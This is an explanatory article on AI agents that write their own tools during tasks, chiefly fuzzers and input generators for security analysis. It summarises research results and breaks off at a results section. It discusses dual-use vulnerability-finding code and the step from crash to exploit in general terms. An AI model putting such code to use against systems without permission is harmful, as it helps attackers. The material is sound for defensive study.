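# AI agents that write their own tools at runtime, and their safety in security analysis

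## Agents, tools and fuzzing

Some AI agents write and run new programs while they work on a task. In security analysis, the search for software faults that an attacker could exploit, these programs are mostly test code, such as a script that builds a malformed file or a program that feeds millions of inputs to a library. Security researchers have written such code by hand for decades. An agent can tailor it to the program under study and run it before anyone has read it, which explains both the appeal of the practice and much of the worry about it.

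### What an agent is made of

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. Without the loop, a language model takes in text, returns text and stops. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, uses this loop to distinguish agents from bare models.

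In the loop, the model still only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the *scaffold*, carries out any action the text names and puts the result into the model's next input. The scaffold holds the agent's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Many people call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) came about because a researcher at a conference couldn't get a consistent account of the two words. From here on, "harness" has only its unrelated fuzzing sense, explained below.

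A *tool* is a program or function that the agent can call. One tool might search source code, and another might query a database of known vulnerabilities. According to *ToFu* (2026), a paper on the security of tool calls, the scaffold gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. A developer usually draws up the list of tools beforehand.

A shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, makes an agent's list of tools open-ended, because the agent can save text as a file and then execute it. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, define a custom tool as simply a script that the environment can execute. Their agent for repairing software started with only a shell. Given a fault in the handling of MARC files, a binary format for publication records, it wrote a small analyser that printed the records in readable form. A code interpreter, which runs whatever code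 the model sends it, gives an agent the same ability. A developer who gives an agent a shell therefore also gives it *runtime tool creation*, the ability to write new tools during the task, whether or not the developer intended it.

### Four degrees of freedom

Agents differ in how much they can change their own tools. The most restricted agents have a fixed list. For example, an agent that sorts alerts for a company's security team might be able to search logs, look up an address in a threat database and open a ticket. If assessing an alert requires a log format that none of those tools can read, the agent cannot create one that can.

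An agent with access to a shell can write throwaway scripts. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put the model Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no instructions on how to use them. A virtual machine can serve as a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. While examining GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, Claude constructed a file that made it crash. A script that builds such a file is useful for only one fault in one program, so losing it with the virtual machine matters little.

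Other agents build a *tool library*, saving what they write for later tasks. An early example outside security is Voyager, which accumulated skills while exploring the video game Minecraft. The nearest security example is *unix-ctf* (2026), which has a library of 155 techniques for working in a Linux shell. Its setting is modelled on capture-the-flag contests, where players search for a hidden string. A language model generated candidate techniques, which had to pass a mechanical check, called an *admission test*, to be included. The library was filled in advance, not during tasks. Saved scripts can also come from other people. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tests whether public packages of instructions and scripts help agents find vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Saving tools matters for safety because agents carry them, sound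 or faulty, into later tasks.

Agents that can rewrite their own scaffold have the most freedom. According to *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), most security agents have fixed prompts, tools and workflows that stay the same from task to task. The paper describes a system that instead revises its scaffold after a failed attempt on a practice target. A model condenses the log, diagnoses the failure and proposes edits to four parts of the agent: the overall strategy prompt, the rules for using the shell, the code that filters what the model sees, and a library of skills. The system reverts any edit that fails a syntax check or a trial start. Several edited variants then attack the same target, and the more promising ones become the basis for the next round.

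None of this alters the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A *self-programming agent*, in the sense used here, changes code around the model and leaves the model alone. The notation in Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, makes the boundary exact. For an agent with a single model it reduces to

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \psi, C, W),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the architecture (the flow of control), $\psi$ the model, $C$ the context of prompts and memory, and $W$ the set of tools. One step of self-change is a function $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$, with $\tau$ the record of what the agent did and $r$ the feedback it got. Writing a tool changes $W$. Rewriting the scaffold can change $C$ and $\Gamma$ as well. In both cases $\psi$ is the same before and after.

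Gao and colleagues use "self-evolving" for a different category. It includes agents that retrain their own models, and it requires a lasting change in behaviour, so a throwaway script would hardly count. The distinction matters in practice because a person can read new code, compare it with the previous version and delete it, but has no comparable way to read a change in weights.

### Fuzzing, from random bytes to generators

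A *fuzzer* is a program that runs another program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Much of the test code that security agents write is a fuzzer or part of one.

This example uses a parser for a tiny invented image format, with a fault in the code that decodes the picture. Each file begins with the three-byte marker "HI!", followed by one byte for the width, one for the height, one byte per pixel and a four-byte checksum computed from everything before it. The parser checks the marker, the size and the checksum in turn, and decodes the picture only if all three are correct.

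Fuzzing a parser requires a *harness*, a program that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the parser. Harnesses are often a few lines long, but they are easy to get wrong. According to the manual for *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, a harness must tolerate empty, huge and malformed inputs and must never exit, because the fuzzer calls it repeatedly within one process. It should also be fast and as deterministic as possible.

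The simplest fuzzer sends random bytes. A random file has the right marker with probability $1/256^3$, about one in 16.8 million, so nearly every file fails at the parser's first `if` statement. A file with the right marker still has only a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the checksum. At 10,000 files a second, the fuzzer would take about half an hour on average to produce a correct marker, and more than 200,000 years to produce a file with both a correct marker and a correct checksum.

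Mutation is the usual remedy: start from valid files and make small random changes, so that most of the structure survives. Coverage guidance then adds a way to tell which changes led somewhere. *Coverage* is the share of a program's code or branches that the tests have run, and the fuzzer measures it with small recording instructions that the compiler inserts at each branch. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, sets out the resulting loop, which runs as follows:

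1. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, the seeds.
2. It picks one, typically favouring those whose mutants have reached new code before.
3. It mutates the pick by flipping bits, replacing bytes, or inserting and deleting blocks.
4. It runs the program on the mutant and records the set of branches that the run takes.
5. If that set contains at least one branch that no input in the pool has taken, the mutant joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.
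6. If the run fails, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Step 5 does most of the work. LLVM's manual has a toy function that fails on exactly the bytes "HI!" and checks them one at a time. An input that begins with "H" gets past the first check and so reaches a new branch. The fuzzer keeps it, and now needs only to find the "I". One search among 16.8 million possibilities has become three searches among 256. In the run that the manual prints, which began with no seeds at all, the last progress line before the crash stands at input 1,832. (Coverage may not deserve all the credit, since libFuzzer also watches the values that a program compares.)

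The checksum defeats this trick because a nearly correct checksum is rejected like any other wrong one, and every change to a pixel makes the old checksum wrong. Real formats have the same problem. PNG images carry a checksum on every chunk, and LLVM's documentation suggests compiling a special version of the program with such checks switched off.

Another way to pass the checks is to use an *input generator*, code that builds random inputs that follow the format and rules of the program under test. For the toy format, the generator would write the marker, pick a random width and height, fill in that many random pixels and compute the checksum last, so every file would reach the decoder. Generators can encode much richer rules than these. Vikram cites CSmith, which produces random C programs free of undefined behaviour for testing compilers, and SQLancer, which produces database queries that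 respect the database's own tables and types. Both find bugs that plain mutation misses. But these generators take a lot of manual work and fit only one kind of target, so an agent that could write them on demand would be useful.

High code coverage does not guarantee that tests will find every bug. Claude found a memory error in the GIF library CGIF that occurs only with a particular sequence of operations and image data that is longer after compression. Carlini and colleagues note that a test suite could run every line and branch of the library and still miss this error.

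### Deciding what counts as a failure

Step 6 of the loop did not explain how the fuzzer detects that a run has failed. It uses a check called the *oracle*. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashed, but this misses many memory errors. If the toy decoder reads one byte past the end of its pixel data, for example, the program will often continue with a garbage value and exit normally.

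LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* is the standard tool for detecting memory errors in programs written in C and similar languages. The compiler adds checks to the program's memory accesses, and the program stops with a report at the first invalid one, such as a read outside an array or the use of memory it has already released. Programs typically run at half speed with these checks. AddressSanitizer is designed to give no false alarms, and its manual tells users who think they have found one to look again. The tool's reports are valuable feedback for an agent because they confirm a fault without relying on the model's judgment.

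It covers little besides memory errors, though. A decoder that swaps width and height produces a wrong picture without breaking any memory rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely set off the failures that automated tools detect. To find them, someone has to write down the rule and check that the software follows it, or compare the output with that of a second program that does the same job.

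Language models can also find vulnerabilities by reading code, but fuzzers still appear to be useful. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs regularly on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the model-based system, BigSleep, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, found 37, with a 25% overlap. This kind of comparison tends to understate overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. On either estimate, a good share of the bugs could be found by only one of the two systems.

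### From a fault to an attack

A *vulnerability* is a fault in software that an attacker could use. A *proof of concept* is an input or script that triggers the vulnerability to show that it is real. An *exploit* is code that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. In the toy parser, the vulnerability might be a decoder that uses the width without checking it, and the proof of concept might be a small file that makes AddressSanitizer stop the program. An exploit would have to turn the same memory error into something useful to an attacker, which is usually much harder and sometimes impossible. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes an agent workflow for vulnerability research that treats analysis, proof of concept and exploitation as separate steps. Not every crash is a serious vulnerability, so Carlini and colleagues had Claude criticise and re-rank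 its crashes, and then had human researchers validate the remaining ones.

All of this code is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. A fuzzer looks for inputs that make a program fail. A maintainer needs the failing input to locate the fault and confirm that a repair works, while an attacker can use the same input to start building an exploit. Fan and colleagues observe that even a finished exploit can serve as proof in a report to the software's makers or in a claim for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting vulnerabilities. Whether the code is used for defence or attack depends on who holds it, whether they have permission to test the target and what they do next, little of which is visible in the code. When Anthropic added new detection of cyber misuse alongside Opus 4.6, it conceded that blocking suspicious traffic would also hinder legitimate research and some defensive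 work.

In the autumn of 2026, the maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, received a batch of such code. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a single email containing 372 vulnerability reports from an Anthropic scanning service, with AddressSanitizer logs and inputs that reproduced the faults. The maintainer found no false positives among them. The project is one person's hobby, and its rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Until the fixes are released, an attacker who obtained the email could use the reports as starting points for attacks.

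## How an agent writes and keeps a tool during a task

Agents follow a similar cycle when they write a tool, from finding a gap in their abilities to storing or deleting the finished code. They differ mainly in how they check a new tool and whether they keep it.

### The tool-making cycle

Suppose an agent has to find out why ten image files in the invented "HI!" format make the parser crash. It prints one file with a standard shell command and gets raw bytes. It needs to see the width, height and checksum as separate fields, but no command on the machine shows them that way.

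Gaps like this are hard to predict, so Xia and colleagues did not have Live-SWE-agent write all its tools at the start. They note that the need for a MARC analyser was not obvious from the outset. They add that a large stock of ready-made tools can overwhelm and mislead a model.

The model then writes a short Python script, and the scaffold saves it and runs it on one image. The script might fail because it tries to read past the end of the file. The scaffold then adds the error message to the model's next input, and the model writes a corrected version. This repeats until the script produces sensible output or the agent runs out of attempts. Once the script works, the agent can inspect all ten images with one short command for each.

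When the task ends, the agent can discard the script, as Live-SWE-agent does, or store it in a tool library. To be stored, the script must pass an admission test, which keeps out broken tools, and have a description so the agent can find it again. When a later task involves a "HI!" file, the scaffold compares the task with the stored descriptions and shows the model the closest matches. If the format has since changed, for example to three bytes per pixel for colour, the agent revises the script and tests it again.

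In symbols, let $T(t)$ be the agent's set of tools at step $t$, which is the component $W$ of Gao and colleagues' notation with the time written in. Let $c$ be a candidate tool, and let $V(c)$ be 1 if it passes the admission test and 0 if it fails. Then

$$T(t+1) = \begin{cases} T(t) \cup \{c\} & \text{if } V(c) = 1, \\ T(t) & \text{if } V(c) = 0. \end{cases}$$

A revision replaces $c$ with a new version $c'$, again only if $V(c') = 1$.

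A tool can pass its test and still be wrong. If the only test image for the "HI!" script is two pixels by two, a script that swaps width and height will pass. The tools that agents keep are often wrong or insecure.

### Origins in 2023

Researchers worked out most of this cycle in 2023, using puzzles and a video game. In *Creator*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a general function for a problem, decide in a separate step how to call it, run the code and correct it from any error message. Their results on MATH, a collection of competition problems, show roughly how much each part contributed. ChatGPT solved 49.8% by writing a one-off program for each problem. Correcting the programs from error messages raised that to 53.9%, then writing general functions raised it to 57.2%, and separating writing a function from calling it raised it to 59.7%.

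The advantage was much smaller on 2,000 questions that the team designed to need new tools, where the method scored 63.8% and the best version of the self-correcting programs scored 62.0%. The method reached 75.7% only when the prompt included hints about the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, so working out which tool to build was apparently a large part of the difficulty.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added the library. Its agent played Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. As the admission test, a second instance of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game whether the program had completed the task. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. The library indexed each successful program by an *embedding* of its description, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For each new task, the agent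 retrieved the five programs that matched most closely.

The library made little difference to the simplest goals. It helped more when Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with unfamiliar tasks. With the library, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, taking 19 rounds on average. Without it, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts and took 36 rounds on average. AutoGPT, a different agent, had failed at all four of the unfamiliar tasks, but it completed three of them at least once when given Voyager's library. Three attempts per condition is very few, but the AutoGPT result shows that one agent can use tools another has written.

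*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) describes a method, LATM, that splits work between an expensive model and a cheaper one. GPT-4, the tool maker, wrote a Python function from three worked examples and tested it on three more. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tool user, then only had to turn each new question into a call to that function. Its accuracy at scheduling meetings rose from 18.9% to 100%. A third model, the dispatcher, decided whether a stored tool fitted a request or the system needed a new one, and was right about 95% of the time.

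GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse at making tools than at using them. On three of the six kinds of task, it failed in all five attempts, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. LATM's admission test was also limited, because when a test failed, the tool maker could rewrite the function call in the test but not the function itself. Cai and colleagues saw error messages lead GPT-4 to correct a mistake in only two cases across 60 trials.

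### When a tool pays for itself

Making a tool costs something once and, if all goes well, saves something on every use. Let $K$ be the cost of making it, $a$ the cost of doing the job once without it, and $b$ the cost with it. Over $n$ uses, the agent spends $na$ without the tool and $K + nb$ with it, so the tool saves money when

$$n > \frac{K}{a - b}.$$

In an example with invented prices, writing and debugging the "HI!" script costs \$0.30 in model usage. Working out one file's fields from raw bytes costs \$0.05, while running the script and reading its output costs \$0.01. The script therefore saves \$0.04 per file, so the threshold is $0.30/0.04 = 7.5$ and the script pays for itself on the eighth file. Over all ten files, the agent saves \$0.10.

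Small changes to these numbers can reverse the conclusion. If only three in five scripts work and the agent has to start over after each failure, the expected cost of a working script is \$0.50. The threshold then rises to 12.5 uses, so ten files are too few. The agent could reach the threshold by reusing the script in later tasks, but if retrieving it from a library adds \$0.02 to each use, the saving per use halves, and even the original \$0.30 script needs more than 15 uses to save money.

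LATM saves money by replacing an expensive model with a cheap one. Cai and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 call at more than 15 times that of a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If making a tool takes five GPT-4 calls (again an invented number) and the price ratio is exactly 15, the tool costs as much as 75 GPT-3.5 Turbo calls. Each request then saves the price of 14 such calls, so the tool pays for itself on the sixth request.

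The formula does not include accuracy. If a tool lets an agent do something it otherwise could not, a single use can justify the work of writing it. A faulty tool may use little compute but give wrong answers for a long time.

### Live-SWE-agent

Xia and colleagues' November 2025 experiments are the most direct test of runtime tool creation because they compare nearly the same agent with and without it. The experiments started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. The scaffold allows at most 250 steps and \$3 per problem.

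Live-SWE-agent differs from the agent it is built on only in the text that the model receives. The initial prompt includes instructions for writing a Python script and running it as a tool, a request for at least a simple file editor, and a note that tools need not be general. After each command, the scaffold prompts the model to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

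Many of the resulting tools duplicated ordinary commands but gave better feedback. For example, the shell's `sed` command reports success even if the text it was supposed to replace is not in the file, so an agent can wrongly assume it made the change. One of the agent's own editing scripts printed a warning in that case. A search script skipped irrelevant folders, showed the lines around each match and stopped after 20 matches, which kept long outputs out of the model's input.

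The MARC analyser ran the project's own MARC-reading code on a chosen file, which no ready-made shell command could do. The agent could therefore also use the analyser to judge possible repairs.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. In each problem, the agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

| Model | Problems solved, plain shell | Problems solved, Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per problem |
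|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | \$0.04 → \$0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | \$0.28 → \$0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | \$0.56 → \$0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | \$0.46 → \$0.48 |

These gains are modest, at 24 extra problems for Claude and 16 for Gemini, but all four models improved. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of problems with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-made tools for viewing and editing files, solved 43.6% with the same model. On a 60-problem subset, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, while the best of three agents that rewrite themselves before deployment solved 56.7%. Each of those three needed more than 500 hours of preparation.

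It is less clear why the method works. In a smaller test on 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool creation, 64% when only the initial prompt asked for tools, and 76% with the message after each step as well. Yet that message barely changed the number of tools, from 2.92 to 3.28 per problem. Xia and colleagues think it led to tools that suited the problem better. Another possibility is that stopping to review progress helps whether or not a tool comes of it. A reminder that asked for reflection without mentioning tools would separate the two explanations. (The gap between 64% and 76% is also only six problems.)

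SWE-bench Verified is now close to useless for ranking the strongest models. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on software specifications, the best score rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. A score of 97% leaves only 15 failures, so the top model must have passed most of these flawed problems. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, so part of the rise in scores may reflect memory of the answers.

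OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but soon withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Live-SWE-agent's advantage in the original comparison still holds. Both agents used the same models on the same problems, so memorised fixes should have helped both. But the benchmark has only three points left to gain, so it cannot show whether an advantage of three to five points persists with current models.

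### Tools that fail on the first attempt

A throwaway script only has to work on the files at hand, but a tool kept for later use also needs a clear interface (a name, a description and a definition of its inputs) and must handle inputs its author did not have in mind. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, measured how well models meet these requirements.

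Their benchmark has 508 reference tools on 86 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools to agents. The model under test receives only a description of what is needed, and must design the interfaces and write a server that provides the tools. The benchmark then checks whether the server runs, compares its interfaces with the reference ones, and runs unit tests that include invalid inputs and boundary cases. Finally, a fixed agent based on a small model, Qwen3-14B, tries to complete tasks with the new tools, and the benchmark measures its success rate relative to what it achieves with the reference tools.

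In one condition, each model wrote everything in one pass; in the other, it had up to ten steps in which it could run the code in a sandbox and repair it.

| Model | Condition | Server ran | Strict unit tests passed | Relative task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | One pass | 75.9% | 16.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | With repair | 94.1% | 24.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One pass | 14.0% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
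| Gemini 3 Flash | With repair | 97.7% | 25.5% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | One pass | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | With repair | 96.4% | 18.0% | 47.2% |

Repair fixed almost all the servers that would not run, but no model passed much more than a quarter of the strict tests. This is probably because a server that fails to start produces an error message that points to the fault, while a function that returns a wrong value for an unusual input usually produces no message. Newer models presumably score higher, but an agent that only checks whether its tool crashes will still miss this kind of error. The agent needs an oracle for its own tools, just as a fuzzer needs one for the program under test.

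### Merging redundant tools

A tool library becomes harder to search as it grows, especially if several agents add to it at once. Ten agents working in parallel may write ten slightly different web-search functions. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges such duplicates.

Yunjue Agent starts with no tools. A manager model looks for suitable tools in the library and, if it finds none, has a developer model write Python functions. An executor model then works on the question. If it discovers partway through that it needs, say, a parser for some type of file, it pauses until the developer has supplied one. The system processes questions in batches. After each batch, one model groups old and new tools by function, and another combines each group into a single tool. If the $B$ questions in a batch lead to new sets of tools $P_1, \dots, P_B$, the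 library becomes

$$T(t+1) = \Phi\big(T(t) \cup P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_B\big),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the grouping and merging.

A merged tool is new code, so it can fail even if every tool that went into it worked. Li and colleagues designed the system for settings where nobody supplies correct answers, and they regard execution as a robust signal because a program either succeeds or raises an error. But a function can also run without an error and return the wrong number, as Tool-Genesis shows.

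The library did stay small, with 97 tools after 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. When the system started four other benchmarks with those tools, its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher than when it started with none, and it wrote no new tools on two of them. Li and colleagues also tracked the ratio of tools created to tool calls, which falls when an agent mostly reuses its tools. The ratio levelled off after about 1,000 questions, by which time most of the improvement in accuracy had also occurred.

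In a test of the value of keeping tools, the same model handled 200 questions separately, with a Python interpreter and no library. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 47.5% to 51.5% for versions of Yunjue Agent with different batch sizes. Only 81.8% of its code executions succeeded, compared with more than 99% of Yunjue's tool calls, and it used about 518 tokens (word fragments that models process) per call, compared with fewer than 190 for Yunjue. The interpreter version finished sooner, in 41 minutes, because it could work on every question in parallel, while the fastest version with a library took 220 minutes.

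Across the five benchmarks, the tools that Yunjue Agent called most often did ordinary things such as searching the web, fetching pages and evaluating arithmetic. A developer could have supplied all of these in advance, so the experiment is good evidence for keeping tools but weaker evidence that the agent has to write them itself.

### When a plain shell is enough

Strong models may no longer need prompting to make tools. *AgentSPEX* (2026), a paper on a language for specifying agents, lists SWE-bench Verified results averaged over Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The plain mini-SWE-agent solved 76.2% of tasks, and Live-SWE-agent solved 74.6%. The difference is too small to show that Live-SWE-agent's extra instructions do harm, but its earlier advantage is gone. SWE-bench's default Verified leaderboard now runs every model in the same shell-only environment.

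The instructions can badly hurt a weak model. In Xia and colleagues' test on 50 problems, GPT-5-nano's score fell from 44% to 14% when it was prompted to write tools. It did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. These results may mean that the prompt helps models that can write a useful script but seldom do so unprompted. This is a guess, because no study has varied the prompt across a wide range of models on a benchmark with room to improve.

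An agent with a plain shell can still write scripts, so these comparisons test only whether urging it to make tools helps. They provide little evidence about what would happen if it could not make tools at all.

Whether a custom tool is worth writing probably depends as much on the task as on the model. For a single text search, using an existing command takes less work than writing a new script. A custom tool is more useful when the data is in an unusual binary format, when the standard commands give misleading feedback, or when the agent has to repeat an operation many times. Security analysis often involves all three, and some security agents already extend their own attack tools. Xia and colleagues expect that finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs will require specialised analysis tools, though they tested only software repair.

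Input generators are the extreme case of repetition. Having a model write one "HI!" file directly might cost an agent a few cents. If the model writes a generator instead, the agent pays for that model call once, and a fuzzer can then use the generator to produce thousands of files a second for little more than the price of electricity.

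## Writing input generators for a specific program

The generator for the toy image format only had to get a file's form right, because the decoder accepted any picture with a correct marker, size and checksum. Most real programs are stricter. A compiler first checks that source code is grammatical, then that it makes sense, for example that every variable exists and has a suitable type. A bug in the code that runs after the second check shows up only on inputs that pass both checks.

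Random inputs rarely pass a program's validity checks. In *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018), Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues tested Maven, which builds Java software from project files written in XML, a format of nested tags. Their generator produced only well-formed XML, but Maven accepted only 0.09% of the files as valid project files. Mutating the raw bytes of valid examples also worked badly. In three-hour runs, AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer that takes this approach, missed five of the ten bugs that the team found behind such checks in a set of Java programs.

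### The cost of writing a generator by hand

CSmith, the generator of C programs mentioned earlier, is an example of what a carefully handwritten generator can do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled each of its programs with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. This oracle works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, and the standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as dereferencing a null pointer.

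CSmith builds a program piece by piece. It picks a construct at random from a table of probabilities and rejects it if the language doesn't allow it at that point. It then works out which variables the new piece might read or change and what each pointer might point to. If the piece could cause undefined behaviour, CSmith drops it and tries again.

CSmith takes 40,000 lines of C++, and the team tuned 80 probabilities by hand. In three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs, at a rough cost of under \$1,000 each. The tool is still useful, and Regehr (2026), who helped write it, cites a test in which a C compiler written by Claude miscompiled 14 of 101 CSmith programs. But very little of the work that went into CSmith would help anyone test a JavaScript engine or a PDF reader.

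### Parametric generators

Padhye and colleagues built Zest, a compromise that takes less effort. It combines a simple generator with coverage guidance. Coverage-guided fuzzers normally mutate files, which tends to break them, so Zest mutates the generator's random choices instead. It uses a *parametric generator*, which takes each of those choices from a stream of bytes that the fuzzer supplies.

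For the toy format, suppose the stream is 2, 2, 10, 20, 30, 40. The generator reads the first two bytes as the width and height and the other four as pixels, then computes the checksum. Each of the changes below still gives a well-formed file. If the fuzzer changes the 30 to 31, one pixel changes and the generator computes a new, correct checksum. If the fuzzer changes the first 2 to 1, the picture needs only two pixels and the last two bytes go unused. If it changes the first 2 to 3, the picture needs six pixels, so the generator draws two more bytes at random.

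Small changes to the stream can still have large effects. In an example from *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), twelve bytes produce a tree with four nodes. The first byte decides whether the tree has a left side. Changing it alters how the generator interprets the bytes that follow, and the result is a tree with two nodes and six unused bytes. A full study, *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing*, compared several fuzzers on seven Java programs. Gentler mutations could raise coverage significantly but took substantial extra computing time, and destructive mutations also helped to discover new code.

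With guidance, Zest found all ten deep bugs, each within ten minutes on average. The same generators without guidance found eight, including one in only 5% of runs and another in 10%. Each generator took one researcher less than two hours to write.

### What Gentoo gives the agent

Gentoo, which Vikram and Rohan Padhye (the first author of the Zest paper) published in April 2026, gives those two hours of work to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The agent gets a terminal, a file editor, the source code of a Java library, the harness that feeds inputs to the library, and instructions for JQF, the fuzzing framework that Zest belongs to. It has to write a parametric generator that covers as many of the library's branches as possible. For up to an hour, it can fuzz for two minutes at a time, look at the inputs the fuzzer saved and revise its code, in any order.

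The three configurations differ in how the agent learns which conditions in the library deserve attention.

| Configuration | Source of the list of important conditions | Mean cost per generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo-Base | None; the agent works from fuzzing statistics and saved inputs | \$7.54 |
| Gentoo-L | The agent reads the source code and ranks the conditions itself | \$12.84 |
| Gentoo-S | A program analyses the code without running it and ranks the conditions by score | \$12.17 |

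### The branch dominance score

Gentoo-S ranks a condition by how much code lies behind it. The analysis treats the library as a *control-flow graph*, a map whose nodes are *blocks*, or stretches of code without any branching, and whose arrows show which block can run after which. A condition has two or more outcomes, each leading to a different block. If $b$ is the block that one outcome leads to, the score of that outcome is

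$$\mathrm{dom}(b) = |R(b) \cap D(b)|.$$

$R(b)$ is the set of blocks the program can reach from $b$. $D(b)$ is the set of blocks that $b$ *dominates*, meaning that every route to them from the program's entry point passes through $b$. $|R(b) \cap D(b)|$ is the number of blocks in both sets. A condition's overall score is the highest score among its outcomes.

Suppose the toy image parser has one block for each of its three checks, a shared block that rejects bad files, and 20 decoder blocks. A correct marker leads to the size check, from which the program can reach 23 blocks: the size check itself, the checksum check, the 20 decoder blocks and the rejection block. The size check dominates all of these except the rejection block, which a wrong marker reaches directly, so a correct marker scores 22. A wrong marker leads only to the rejection block and scores 1.

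(The set $R(b)$ does little work here. If the program can reach a block at all, and $b$ dominates that block, then there must be a route from $b$ to it. The intersection only screens out dead code.)

The score doesn't account for how hard an outcome is to trigger. In Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, the highest-scoring conditions were in the code that splits text into words and symbols. Almost any text exercises those conditions, and more than 10,000 inputs had already taken all their branches. The agent in Gentoo-L ranked conditions by reading the source itself, and picked ones in the parser that only a structured JavaScript program can reach.

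### The ChocoPy type checker

After each trial session, Gentoo-S and Gentoo-L also report to the agent how many saved inputs took each branch of each listed condition. Vikram and Padhye illustrate this with the compiler for ChocoPy, a small version of Python for teaching, in which programs declare the type of every variable. One condition in the type checker tests whether both sides of a `+` have the same type.

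| Outcome | Example | Blocks controlled | Saved inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type on both sides | `1 + 2` | 10 | 798 |
| Lists with different element types | `[1, 2] + ["hello"]` | 40 | 24 |

In the second case the compiler has to work out the most specific type that fits both kinds of element, which takes more code. So the branch with four times as much code behind it got 24 of 822 inputs, or 2.9%. (The paper lists an overall score of 50 for this condition. That is the sum of the two branches, whereas the formula takes the maximum and gives 40.)

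An ordinary coverage report would mark both branches as covered and move on. These counts point to a particular weakness in the generator, and the agent has to find the line responsible. A natural way to write valid programs is to choose one type and use it on both sides of the `+`, which keeps the generator out of the larger branch. In outline, the repair is to choose the second type separately:

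```
left  = choose("int", "bool", "str")
right = choose("int", "bool", "str")    # was: right = left
write(list_of(left) + " + " + list_of(right))
```

Two thirds of these additions would now mix types. If a variable stores the result, the generator must also declare that variable as a list of the more general type, or the program will fail a different check. Unlike a fuzzer that flips bytes, a model can make changes like this, which require some understanding of the language.

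### Results on seven libraries

Vikram and Padhye ran each configuration five times on each of seven libraries. Of the 105 attempts, 101 produced a generator that compiled. They then fuzzed for three hours with each generator and compared its branch coverage with that of a human-written generator from earlier research.

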